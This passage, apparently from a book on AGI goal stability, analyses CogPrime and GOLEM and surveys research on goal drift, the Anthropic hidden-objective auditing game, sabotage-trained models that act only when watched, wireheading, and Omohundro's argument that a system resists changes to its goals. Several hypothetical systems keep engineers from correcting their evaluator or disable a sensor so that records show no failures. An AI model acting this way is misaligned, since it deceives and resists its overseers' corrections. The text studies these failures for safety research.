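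A CogPrime system playing the same game would have an advantage because its store would contain the goal of collecting the coin. Each time it ran to the wall and missed the coin, it could lower its estimate of how well that procedure served the goal and try another. This would work only if it correctly perceived that it had missed the coin.

### An aim that no file states

In CoinRun, anyone watching the screen can see the mistake, but a system that can talk might conceal its aim. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave a language model a hidden aim and tested whether other people could discover it.

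Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges, and they make systematic errors. Researchers taught a language model about a number of these errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model began doing other things it believed reward models rate highly, including things its training had not rewarded. It seems to have acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models.

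Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it, and three of them found its aim. The result gives some hope that people can discover an aim that no file states by investigating the system itself. But it comes from a single model whose makers had chosen the aim and knew the right answer, so it can't show how often people would find an aim that had arisen by accident. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released their own version of the model so that others could test auditing methods on it.

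### Agents with a written goal

Many agents that run on language models have a written goal in their system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how firmly such a goal controls what an agent does.

Each agent managed investments for a fictional firm called Apex Capital, with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agent then received emails and news articles urging the opposite aim, but no direct instruction to change its goal. Every stock suited one aim or the other, so the researchers could use the agent's purchases to measure how far it drifted from its assigned goal. An agent that put 80 percent of its budget into stocks that suited its goal without pressure, and 60 percent under pressure, would have a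 drift score of 0.2. The researchers tested four models and ran each test 20 times with random variations.

When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximize profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, while those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt emphasized that the assigned goal was the agent's only one and that it should ignore the other completely.

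In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profits temporarily, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it did not sell quite all the stocks it should have.

Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour. To test this, they replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense. The agents that had drifted most in the original test also tended to do worst in this one, as one would expect if they were copying what came before. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

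In the hardest setting, which combined the switch with the hostile emails and articles, they also asked each agent at the end what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, but GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of its runs. GPT-4o mini's written instructions had not changed, so an observer would have learned more about what it was pursuing by asking it than by reading them.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models and a more explicit prompt. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted under pressure, while the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several models continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the written goal.

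Another of their experiments closely resembles the editing test for an explicit goal. After an agent had spent 15 steps maximizing profits, the researchers changed the goal in its original instructions to minimizing emissions and let it continue for ten more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, though the version of Claude that reasons at length before acting did much better. The goal was in plain English at the top of the instructions, yet editing it had no useful effect on the models that did not switch.

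Some of the apparent drift may have been confusion. GPT-5-mini strayed from the goal until the prompt included an explicit instruction to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. Most of the agents also recovered far more easily from GPT-4o mini's bad example when they were arranging an emergency-room queue than when they were trading stocks. Menon and colleagues ran only ten variations of each trading test and five of each emergency-room test, and the correct action was always fairly clear.

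### From language models to CogPrime

CogPrime has an advantage over these agents in how it would use its goals. A language model receives its goal as text, along with the emails, the news and its own earlier replies, and a single network turns it all into the next action. Nothing forces the network to give the goal any particular weight. CogPrime would multiply its estimates by the weights in the goal store, so editing a weight would necessarily change the scores. An agent that chose its actions by those scores could hardly ignore an edit the way Qwen3-235B did.

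But CogPrime could develop similar habits. It strengthens associations between items it uses together, so months of building towers would make it more likely to direct attention to towers. Similarly, a long run of profit-seeking made some language models more likely to keep seeking profits. This is only an analogy, because attention in CogPrime works quite differently from a language model's processing of text, but it is a reason to test how a CogPrime system behaves when its goal changes after long practice.

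The drift scores themselves apply only to the particular models tested, which chose between two goals in a simple simulation. The hidden-objective experiment is relevant to the extent that a CogPrime system contains large trained networks. Goertzel's 2012 design used such networks mainly for perception and movement, so a builder who relied on them for more of the system's thinking would increase the risk of hidden objectives.

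### Using the store to find the fault

A readable store is still useful in a system with unreliable learned parts, because it lets people check one possible source of error. When the robot keeps building strange things, the engineer can open the store, see the weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and conclude that the fault is elsewhere. The engineer can then check the estimates, where a score of 0.8 for pleasing the teacher will seem odd if the teacher has been complaining. If one large network had learned the whole behaviour, its aims and beliefs would be mixed in the same connection strengths.

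People can also compare the system's conduct with its stored goals. If the stored goal is to please the teacher and the teacher is unhappy, something is wrong, and people can stop the system before they know the cause.

One could object that this warning doesn't require a goal store. The CoinRun agent's programmers could also read its objective in the reward code, and they could tell that the agent had gone wrong by comparing that objective with its behaviour. But changing the reward after training would not have changed what the agent did. CogPrime would keep using its stored goals while running, so people could edit them, and the system could itself detect that its actions were not achieving them. This is most useful against wrong beliefs, which the system can correct from experience. It helps less against a learned part with a goal of its own, which may get good results until circumstances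 change, and least against habits and play that never use the scores.

The warning may also come late. The CoinRun agent acted consistently with its intended goal in every training level. In a more recent auditing exercise, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. The models did this when people at Anthropic used them but generally not otherwise, even though nobody had trained them to avoid detection. Anyone who compared what the models did in ordinary use with their instructions would probably have found nothing wrong.

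Inspectors would therefore have to create situations in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions, as the researchers did by moving the coin. For the block-building robot, they could bring in a teacher who raises her eyebrows when she is annoyed. A CogPrime process called map formation might also help inspectors find habits to test. It searches the system's own activity for large-scale patterns and records them as new items in the Atomspace. Goertzel intended it to help the system think, but it could also record a habit in a form inspectors can examine. Most Atoms have no English label, so inspectors would then have to work out which habit the new item represented.

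## GOLEM: a fixed evaluator outside the part that changes

CogPrime keeps its goals in the same network that its learning processes constantly revise. GOLEM puts its goal in a separate component, which scores possible futures by how well they fulfil that goal. Search programs can then rewrite most of the rest of the system, including the program that chooses its actions. Goertzel intended the design to preserve an AGI's original goal even if it improved itself until its makers could no longer understand it.

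### From a blog post to a journal paper

Goertzel had already written about goal drift in a short 2008 blog post, *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*. He said he had found some new ways to formalize the problem but certainly hadn't solved it.

He proposed a solution in another post, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (March 2010). He called a system "steadfast" if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period. He treated steadfastness as a separate problem from giving the system a beneficial goal, since a method for keeping goals stable would work equally well for a bad one. The title came from a friend who joked, when Goertzel described the problem to her, that the AGI needed a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals. He realized that his design already contained something similar.

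*GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) presented the design in a special journal issue, *Risks of artificial general intelligence* (2014), edited by Müller. The paper came directly after Yampolskiy's survey of wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own measure of success.

GOLEM is a "meta-architecture", a framework that can contain different AGI designs. OpenCog, for example, could supply the first versions of the programs that GOLEM would later replace. A CogPrime system inside GOLEM would still have its own goal store, but as part of a replaceable program. If a program with a different goal store, or none at all, seemed likely to produce better results, GOLEM would switch to it. An inspector would have to read the separate evaluator to learn what the whole system was selecting for.

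### The components

The 2010 post lists seven components, and *The General Theory of General Intelligence* adds an eighth, the Memory Manager. In the version that Goertzel calls "fixed GOLEM", they work as follows:

| Component | What it does | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator | Scores each possible future world by how well it fulfils the goal | No other component |
| Historical Repository | Stores the system's past states and actions, with information about its surroundings | New records change its contents, but its structure is fixed |
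| Memory Manager | Decides which records to keep | The Metaprogram can replace it |
| Operating Program | Chooses the system's actions | The Metaprogram can replace it |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely each possible world is if a given Operating Program runs | The Metaprogram can replace it |
| Searcher | Looks for programs that do well by a given standard | The Metaprogram can replace it |
| Tester | Checks how well a Predictor would have forecast the past | No other component |
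| Metaprogram | Uses the Searcher to find better programs and divides computing resources among the searches | No other component |

A "possible world" here includes the state of the system's own programs as well as its surroundings. The Evaluator can therefore give a low score to a future in which the surroundings look fine but the system has lost one of its fixed parts.

### One cycle of self-improvement

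Suppose a GOLEM system manages a reservoir above a town. The Evaluator gives high scores to futures in which the town has enough water and the valley doesn't flood. The Operating Program opens and closes the sluices, and the Repository records the rainfall, the water level and each action.

The Metaprogram uses a fixed method to divide computing resources among the searches for a better Searcher, a better Predictor and a better Operating Program. When the Searcher finds a candidate Predictor, the Tester tries it on old records, which is called backtesting. It might give the candidate the data up to the end of March and compare its forecast for April with what happened. If the candidate does better than the current Predictor, the Metaprogram installs it.

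The Searcher then finds a candidate Operating Program that lowers the reservoir before storms. The Predictor estimates that this program has an 80 percent chance of leading to a year with enough water and no flood, a 15 percent chance of a summer shortage and a 5 percent chance of a flood. The Evaluator scores those futures at 0.9, 0.4 and 0. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives 0.72 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.78. If the current program scores 0.70, the Metaprogram replaces it. The new program then controls the sluices, and its results go into the Repository for later cycles.

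In general, the Metaprogram chooses the program *P* with the highest value of

Σ Pr(*W* | *P*) × *U*(*W*)

where the sum covers all the possible worlds *W*, Pr(*W* | *P*) is the Predictor's estimate of the probability of *W* if *P* runs, and *U*(*W*) is the Evaluator's score for *W*.

Goertzel's post describes this standard both as the highest probability of achieving the goal and as the maximum expected achievement of it. These are equivalent if every future is either a complete success or a complete failure, but they can differ if success comes in degrees. For example, a program that always produces a future worth 0.6 has a higher expected score than one with an even chance of 1 or 0, but only the second has any chance of complete success. The formula uses the expected score, which people who would be harmed by a failure would probably prefer.

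The Predictor also evaluates each Searcher by rating the programs it finds. The Predictor's estimates therefore influence every choice of Searcher and Operating Program, but the only check on the Predictor is its record on past data.

### Why the goal should survive

The selection rule alone doesn't protect the goal, because a program might manage the reservoir very well for years and destroy the Metaprogram in the process. Goertzel therefore made preserving the meta-architecture part of the goal. The Evaluator gives low scores to futures in which the architecture has broken down, so a program that the Predictor forecasts will break it should score lower than one that keeps it intact. The selected program leaves in place the parts that will choose its successor by the same standard, and the same reasoning applies to every later replacement, however intelligent the programs become.

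Goertzel thought one could very likely prove that such a system would keep its architecture while pursuing its goal, assuming that the Evaluator works correctly and "no one messes with the underlying hardware". He had gotten partway through a proof the day before, but more practical matters distracted him, so he published the claim as a conjecture. In the abstract of the 2014 paper, he claims to give "an informal but careful argument" that GOLEM may be able to preserve its initial goals while radically improving its general intelligence. In 2021 he still described the argument as a sketch.

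Yudkowsky wanted proofs about what an AI is trying to do. Goertzel expected such proofs to be much easier if they could assume that some parts of the AI never change. The fixed parts are fairly basic, and he thought they left room for a wide range of goals and programs.

The conjecture implies little about how much the system will improve. A GOLEM system that rejected every new program would be steadfast by the 2010 definition. By 2021, Goertzel had included radical improvement in his definition of steadfastness, and he acknowledged that it might be hard to formally prove that any particular system would improve at a useful rate.

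### The prediction that the argument needs

The argument depends on the Predictor recognizing which programs would break the architecture. An invented example shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose the current Operating Program scores 0.6 and the Searcher has found a rival. If the rival takes over, there is a 0.9 probability that it will disable the Evaluator. The Evaluator scores such a world at 0.1, because the architecture has broken down, and any other world the rival might produce at 0.95. The rival's true score is

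0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.185

so the Metaprogram should reject it. But if the Predictor puts the probability of disabling the Evaluator at only 0.1, the calculation becomes

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.865

and the Metaprogram adopts the rival. The error doesn't have to be this large. The rival wins whenever the Predictor puts the probability below about 0.41.

The Evaluator worked correctly in this example, since it gave the bad world a low score, and nobody had tampered with the hardware when the Metaprogram made its choice. Goertzel's second assumption would exclude this example if disabling the Evaluator counted as tampering with the hardware, but the argument would then be assuming that the failure it was supposed to prevent doesn't happen.

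It's also unclear what "fixed" protects against. The Metaprogram might be able to install programs only in certain places, which would stop it from overwriting the Tester no matter what the Predictor estimated. But the Operating Program also acts in the outside world, where it could persuade an engineer to replace the computer that runs the Tester. The goal of preserving the architecture is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if the Predictor foresees the replacement.

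A much harsher penalty would help up to a point. If the Evaluator scored a world without a working Evaluator at −10, the rival would score −0.145 even with the Predictor's mistaken estimate, and the Metaprogram would reject it. But the Predictor might estimate the probability of losing the Evaluator at 0.01 instead of 0.1. The rival would then score about 0.84, and the Metaprogram would accept it. The Metaprogram would also reject a harmless improvement if the Predictor wrongly estimated a 5 percent chance that it would disable the Evaluator, because the improvement would score only about 0.40. A harsher penalty can therefore make the system more cautious, but it also slows improvement.

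The search makes such mistakes more likely to matter. Suppose the Searcher finds 1,000 programs that are each worth 0.6, and the Predictor's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.05. The top-rated program will have an estimated value of about 0.76 on average, because the Predictor overestimates it the most. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. A Predictor could therefore be accurate about most programs and still be wrong about the one the Metaprogram chooses.

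### Why past data cannot settle it

Goertzel gave the Tester the job of keeping the Predictor accurate. This should work well for things that happen often, such as storms. Suppose two Predictors make the same forecasts for every day in the Repository, but one puts the probability that the rival will disable the Evaluator at 0.9 and the other puts it at 0.1. If nothing has ever disabled the Evaluator, the records can't distinguish them, so the Tester has to give both the same score. If the mistaken Predictor were instead slightly better at forecasting rain, the Tester would prefer it.

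More data of the same kind, such as another ten years of rainfall records, won't help because it contains no information about disabled Evaluators. The first real case would provide some, but by then the system would have lost the component meant to keep it pursuing its goals.

A Predictor may still be able to foresee an unprecedented event. If a program would cut the power to the computer running the Evaluator, a Predictor with a model of how computers work should be able to infer what would happen, as people often do in similar cases. But the Tester can't confirm that a Predictor will reason correctly about the new case. It can only check related predictions, such as what happened when other computers lost power.

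Tests on damaged copies could fill part of the gap. In *Goals That Grow Back*, written around the time of the 2026 AGI conference, Goertzel suggests copying a system into an isolated test environment, damaging it in controlled ways, and measuring how well its goals recover. He would then check the measurements against kinds of damage left out of the original tests. Designers could use the same method to give GOLEM's Repository examples of copies that had lost their Evaluators. The Tester would then have relevant cases, although a program might behave differently in the real system.

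*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes a related use of tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which modifies its own source code and keeps descendants that do well on benchmarks. The scores come from actual trials, so this method doesn't rely on a Predictor to estimate how well a program will do. But the paper warns that benchmark gains don't by themselves establish safety, or improvement outside the situations tested. A program that would disable its evaluator only when managing a real reservoir could pass every benchmark.

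The Memory Manager can also distort the Tester's results. If it deletes the records of a Predictor's worst forecasts, that Predictor will do better in backtests. A Memory Manager that discards unusual events to save space would have the same effect, even if nobody intended it. The Tester would still run as designed, but on misleading evidence. Because the Memory Manager is replaceable and supplies the fixed Tester's evidence, the system's adaptable parts can circumvent a fixed one, a weakness that Goertzel later raised against immutable parts.

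### Tyler's objection

In a comment on the 2010 post, Tim Tyler wrote that the first thing to prove about such systems is that they won't wirehead themselves. Goertzel answered that a GOLEM system could wirehead itself only by modifying its meta-architecture or its Evaluator. A proof that the meta-architecture would stay the same, under appropriate assumptions, would therefore also show that the system wouldn't wirehead itself.

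The design has a defence against changes to the Evaluator, similar to Omohundro's argument about the chess machine that counts its wins. GOLEM uses its present Evaluator to score a future in which something has altered the Evaluator, so the scores the altered version would give don't affect the decision. GOLEM is therefore unlikely to select a program that would bring about such a future, provided that the Predictor correctly predicts what the program would do.

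However, Goertzel's reply depends on a proof that he didn't have. The conjectured proof would also assume that the Evaluator does its job correctly. If this means only that the Evaluator is correct at the start, the reply is incomplete, because someone still has to show that the system won't alter it. If it means that the Evaluator will always be correct, the reply is circular, because the proof assumes that the system never corrupts the Evaluator, which is a large part of what Tyler wanted proved.

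Goertzel's claim that there are only two ways to wirehead is also doubtful. Suppose the Operating Program disconnects the flood gauge in the valley. The Repository then records no floods, even if the valley floods, and a Predictor that always forecasts a dry valley passes its backtests. The Evaluator gives the predicted dry future a high score. The Metaprogram, Tester and Evaluator are unchanged, and the Evaluator has correctly scored the description it received. The system could avoid this if the Predictor distinguished between a dry valley and a missing gauge, and the Evaluator penalized the missing gauge. A proof that the architecture stays the same wouldn't show that either component does this.

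GOLEM therefore doesn't overturn Yampolskiy's conclusion that wireheading remains unsolved. It reduces the incentive to change the Evaluator but still relies on learned programs to describe the world accurately.

### Who or what evaluates

The term "Goal Evaluator" describes a function without specifying what would perform it. Goertzel considered building the Evaluator the same way as the rest of GOLEM. It would then need its own evaluator, which he called the "Chinese Grandparent", and that one might need another. The series has to end with something built differently. He suggested a human, hard-wired code, or Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV), his proposal for using a computer to combine the goals of many people.

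A human could not do the Evaluator's job directly. If the Metaprogram compared 1,000 candidate programs in one cycle and the Predictor described 1,000 possible worlds for each, the Evaluator would have to score a million worlds. A person who judged one world a minute for eight hours a day would need 2,083 working days, or more than eight years, to finish the cycle. Human judgment could guide the system only through a program that applied it automatically.

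Hard-wired code would be fast and readable. For the reservoir, a short formula using the water level and the amount delivered to the town might be adequate. For a goal such as keeping people safe, the code would have to distinguish people who are safe from people who are locked indoors. A program that can do this reliably would probably have to learn from examples, so it might be as hard to read as any other learned part. Freezing it would stop it from changing but wouldn't make it easier to understand.

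The problem is worse for an Evaluator than for most learned programs, because the Searcher looks for whatever scores highly. If the Evaluator mistakenly gives a high score to some strange future, a better Searcher is more likely to find a program that leads there. Goertzel recognized that it was hard to estimate how well the Evaluator would work in the real world, and he thought its hardest task would be revising the details of its goal sensibly as the world changed.

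### What people can read

The Tester and Metaprogram are the easiest parts to inspect. People could check them thoroughly before starting the system, and the checks would stay valid as long as those parts remained fixed. The Repository also helps inspectors because it records the system's past states and actions, though only those the Memory Manager has kept.

The Operating Program, Predictor and Searcher are harder to inspect. The first versions might come from OpenCog, and people would know something about how those worked. Their replacements would come from a search that rewards good results but not readability. After many cycles, the program controlling the sluices could be unlike anything a person had written. An inspector could read the Evaluator to learn which futures the system was selecting for, but would still need to understand the Predictor to know whether the system was selecting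 the right programs.

Designers could make readability part of the goal, since the Evaluator also scores the state of the system's programs. But they would have to define it in a way that a fixed component could measure. Program length is easy to measure, but a short program can still be obscure, as Lenat found with Eurisko's rule H59. A strong preference for readable programs would also make the system reject some better programs that are harder to read.

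The design does give people a good moment to intervene, just before the Metaprogram installs a new Operating Program. Designers could pause the system then and display the probabilities and scores behind the decision. In the earlier example, an engineer would see that the rival had an estimated 10 percent chance of disabling the Evaluator. That should alarm even someone who couldn't read the rival's code, and the engineer could demand more tests. This would help less if the Predictor had failed to consider that possibility, or if the system changed programs thousands of times a day.

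### Correcting the Evaluator

People may also discover that the Evaluator is wrong. Suppose the engineers realize that it ignores the fish downstream and plan to replace it. The current Evaluator gives 0.1 to futures in which someone has replaced it and 0.8 to futures in which the reservoir runs as before. If a program lets the engineers into the control room, and there is a 50 percent chance that they then make the change, it scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. A program that keeps them out scores 0.8, so the Metaprogram will choose that one.

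The goal of preserving the architecture therefore works against legitimate repairs as well as sabotage. Designers could protect only the existence of some Evaluator, not its contents. This would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because a future run for the benefit of fish might still score lower by the old standard. They could also make an exception for authorized corrections, but the Evaluator would then have to recognize genuine authorization. Approval from engineers whom the system had misled should not count.

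Goertzel's 2021 account also describes an "adaptive GOLEM", in which experience can change every component. He thought this version would learn better than the fixed one, and he found it peculiar to constrain an advanced system permanently by the requirements of much less advanced ones. But he considered the fixed version more suitable for proofs of ongoing safety. The adaptive version would need a way to judge a proposed new Evaluator. If it used the current Evaluator, it would tend to reject changes that would correct that Evaluator's mistakes. The safety of the whole system would depend on any other standard it used instead.

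Goertzel didn't necessarily expect the fixed version to last forever. When a commenter objected in 2010 that systems with inflexible goals were certain to become extinct in the long run, he tended to agree, but said that medium-term strategies were still interesting. He imagined AGIs staying faithful to humanity's collective goals long enough for people to gradually become something like gods themselves. He had written in the post that GOLEM's basic scheme was "not extraordinarily impractical", because it could start from OpenCog or another working design. But by October of that year, he suspected GOLEM would need an infeasible amount of computing power.

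## Goal drift under self-modification

GOLEM is designed to keep its goal steady by leaving the component that scores possible futures unchanged. CogPrime has no such component, and Goertzel expected an advanced version to rewrite itself thoroughly, so its stated goals would have to survive the rewriting. In his 2008 post *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, he described goal drift as an unintended side effect of a system's revisions to its own code.

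In a system with a goal store, this could happen in three ways:

- The stored text changes. A revision turns "keep people safe" into "prevent injuries", and illness drops out.
- The text stays the same, but the processes that serve it change. The system installs a faster planner that considers only actions it can score in a hundredth of a second. Asking people what they want takes longer to score, so the system stops asking.
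- A subgoal outlives the goal it served. The system clears people out of corridors because it believes that crowded corridors are dangerous in a fire, and it keeps clearing them when there is no longer any risk of fire.

A checksum on the goal's entry would catch the new wording, but not the effect of the faster planner or the leftover subgoal. To catch the planner's effect, people would have to compare how the old and new versions of the system behave in the same situations. To catch the leftover subgoal, they would need to know why the system adopted it, and the system may have kept no record of the reason.

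### Subgoals that outlive their reasons

Pei Wang, who designed the reasoning system NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), thinks no truly intelligent system can avoid leftover subgoals. He gives his reasons in *The self-organization of goals*, a section of his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*.

People give NARS its original goals, and it uses its beliefs to derive further ones. If it has goal A and believes that B leads to A, B may become a goal too. Because pursuing B immediately might ruin something more important, NARS first adjusts B's "desire-value", a number that measures how desirable B is in light of all the goals the system has considered so far. B becomes a goal only if this number is high enough.

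From then on, NARS processes B independently of A. It doesn't keep the link between them permanently, so B can remain active after the system has achieved or abandoned A. B can even interfere with A. Wang calls this "goal alienation" and traces it to the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1937 idea of functional autonomy. People do this too. For example, they pursue music and games for fun, though Wang thinks these usually began as means to other ends.

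This is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's 2001 design, in which a subgoal loses its value as soon as the reason for it disappears. Wang objects partly because a system with limited time and memory can't remember every derivation and consult it whenever it works on a goal. He also thinks that old subgoals are often worth keeping, because other goals may need them or the system may need them again later. For example, a robot that dropped the goal of keeping its battery charged every time it finished an errand would soon run out of power.

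Wang considers preventing goal alienation by letting the system derive only goals that it can prove consistent with its original ones. He argues that this would produce a conventional computer, which does only what its users literally ask. "To ban it means to ban intelligence all together," he writes of goal alienation.

That seems too strong, because a system could record reasons only for the few hundred subgoals that most affect people and review those once a day. CogPrime's subgoals also receive attention currency from the goals they serve, so a subgoal should fade when its parent goal stops supplying it, though habits formed while pursuing it might persist.

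Wang is more persuasive when he argues that controlling the original goals isn't enough. The derived goals also depend on the system's beliefs, which come from experience, so the system's education matters as much as its starting goals. In NARS, the original goals may not stay dominant. The system also keeps removing low-priority goals to save resources, and Wang makes no exception for the original ones.

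All of this can happen without a system rewriting its code, but self-modification could make a leftover subgoal much harder to remove. If the corridor-clearing system wrote a special program for clearing corridors, that program might never use the system's beliefs about fire.

### How small losses compound

If each revision preserves 99 percent of what matters about a goal, the share that remains after *n* revisions is 0.99ⁿ. After 200 revisions, that is about 13 percent, though no single revision would have looked alarming. To keep 90 percent after 200 revisions, each one would have to preserve about 99.95 percent.

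This calculation assumes that the losses are independent. Each revision destroys a fresh 1 percent of whatever remains, regardless of what earlier revisions destroyed, and nothing restores what the system has lost. (It also treats "what matters" as a quantity that someone could measure, and nobody has measured it for any AGI design.)

Real revisions might do less damage. If all 200 left out the same rare situation, they would do no more harm than one, and 99 percent of the original goal would remain. The system might also repair itself. If, after each revision, it compared itself with a record of the original goal and restored a tenth of whatever was missing, the share preserved would settle at about 92 percent.

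But a revision might damage the processes that judge later revisions. Suppose the first loss is 1 percent and each later loss rate is 2 percent higher than the one before, so that the second is 1.02 percent. Only about 4 percent would remain after 100 revisions, compared with 37 percent if the rate stayed constant. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the system detects its losses and has the goal of reversing them.

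### Why a system might guard its goals

The best-known argument for expecting a self-modifying system to keep its goals is in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008). Much like Yudkowsky and colleagues' argument about Gandhi and the pill, it holds that a system judges a proposed change by its current goals. Omohundro has illustrated this with a chess robot that someone wants to modify so that it also values checkers. Because the current robot values only chess and the modified one would play less of it, the robot resists the change, although nobody programmed it to value its own goals.

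The argument depends on which goals the system uses to judge the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized it in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and explored situations where it fails. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and evaluates the future by its current utility function. An agent that rated each future by the goals it would have by then could give itself a goal that anything satisfies, and one that didn't realize an edit would affect its later behaviour would have no reason to avoid a bad edit.

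Omohundro also allowed for exceptions. A system that had become very poor might accept payment for changing its goals to promote someone's products, and a defeated military system might agree to give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. An AI that could be blackmailed might also do better if it gave itself an overwhelming aversion to giving in, provided that potential blackmailers believed the change was real. In all these cases, the system abandons part of its goals because doing so serves its present goals.

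This motive works best against deliberate changes to the stored text. To reject the faster planner, the system would have to foresee that the planner would stop asking people what they want, and as with GOLEM's Predictor, much can depend on that forecast. The corridor subgoal might never come up for a decision. The motive also makes a system resist its designers' corrections, as GOLEM would.

This drive conflicts somewhat with another that Omohundro expected. He thought self-improving systems would want to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. A system with the loose goal of keeping people safe would then have to decide exactly how much inconvenience is worth a small reduction in risk. It could easily choose a figure nobody intended while believing it had only made its goal more precise.

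### Changing only what one can prove

A system could avoid compounding losses by accepting only revisions it had proved beneficial, as long as the assumptions behind its proofs were true. Schmidhuber (2009) describes such a design, the Gödel machine, in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove theorems about them. When it proves that making a rewrite now would yield more utility than leaving the software alone, the machine makes the rewrite. A rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

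If the machine leaves its software alone, it can keep searching and might find a better rewrite later. A rewrite therefore has to be better than continuing to search, as well as better than the present program. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, relative to what the machine can prove.

The machine must ignore every improvement that it can't prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that, in any given system of axioms, some true statements have no proof. A real machine would also run out of time to find many of the proofs that do exist. It might therefore keep its goal perfectly but improve very little.

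A proof would not make the goal a good one either. In Schmidhuber's typical version, utility is the expected sum of future rewards, and the machine receives those rewards as inputs. If it could prove that taking control of those inputs would increase the sum, the proof would support wireheading.

### The Löbian obstacle

Proof becomes harder to use when a system builds a successor that will do its own reasoning. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve successors like themselves. The name refers to the way the pattern repeats, like tiles on a floor.

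An agent might act only when it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe, and might want to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because a more capable agent will think of actions that its builder didn't. The builder's trust therefore has to rest on what it knows about the successor in general, a requirement that *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls the "Vingean Principle" and attributes to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In this case, the builder needs to prove that whenever *T* proves an action safe, the action really is safe.

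Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules this out, even though the builder already relies on *T* for its own decisions. For any statement *S*, if *T* can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* can already prove *S*.

Let *S* be "opening the sluice tomorrow is safe". The builder can prove that it should trust the successor's proof of *S* only if it can also prove *S* on its own, in which case it doesn't need the successor's proof. If *T* could prove its own reliability for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1.

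The builder could still approve a successor that used a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor could approve only an agent with an even weaker system. If the builder started with 100 levels of strength, its line would end after 100 successors, each able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

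### Trust without certainty

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues build on this and look for conditions under which such an agent would have no motive to modify itself.

An agent can have a motive to modify itself even if its goals are stable. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin lands heads, however, an ordinary agent sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. An ordinary agent that knew this about itself would want to rewrite its decision procedure before the toss, even though it valued money exactly as before.

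Demski and colleagues therefore study agents that use updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. It pays the $10, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues' most informative theorem shows that, under demanding assumptions, an agent of this kind never strictly prefers to modify itself. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and can't trigger further modifications. The agent must also judge the value of its best future action before knowing which action that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call the restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe" and describe their results as mathematical sketches.

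An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself may be indifferent, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it won't modify itself. The theorem also concerns what the agent wants, whereas Goertzel's drift comes from changes with effects the system didn't expect. Demski and colleagues suspect that even the most realistic theorems will need some limits on self-modification. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

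*Understanding Trust* has prompted at least one attempt to weaken the chess-move assumption, in an unsigned and unreviewed note titled *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*. Its main claim is that a small error in the agent's estimate weakens the conclusion by only the same small amount, and that the average error can shrink to zero as the agent learns. If this is correct, it is an improvement over errors that multiply. But the total error can keep growing even as the average shrinks to zero, and one early mistake might be enough to rewrite the goal.

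### Goertzel's snowflake

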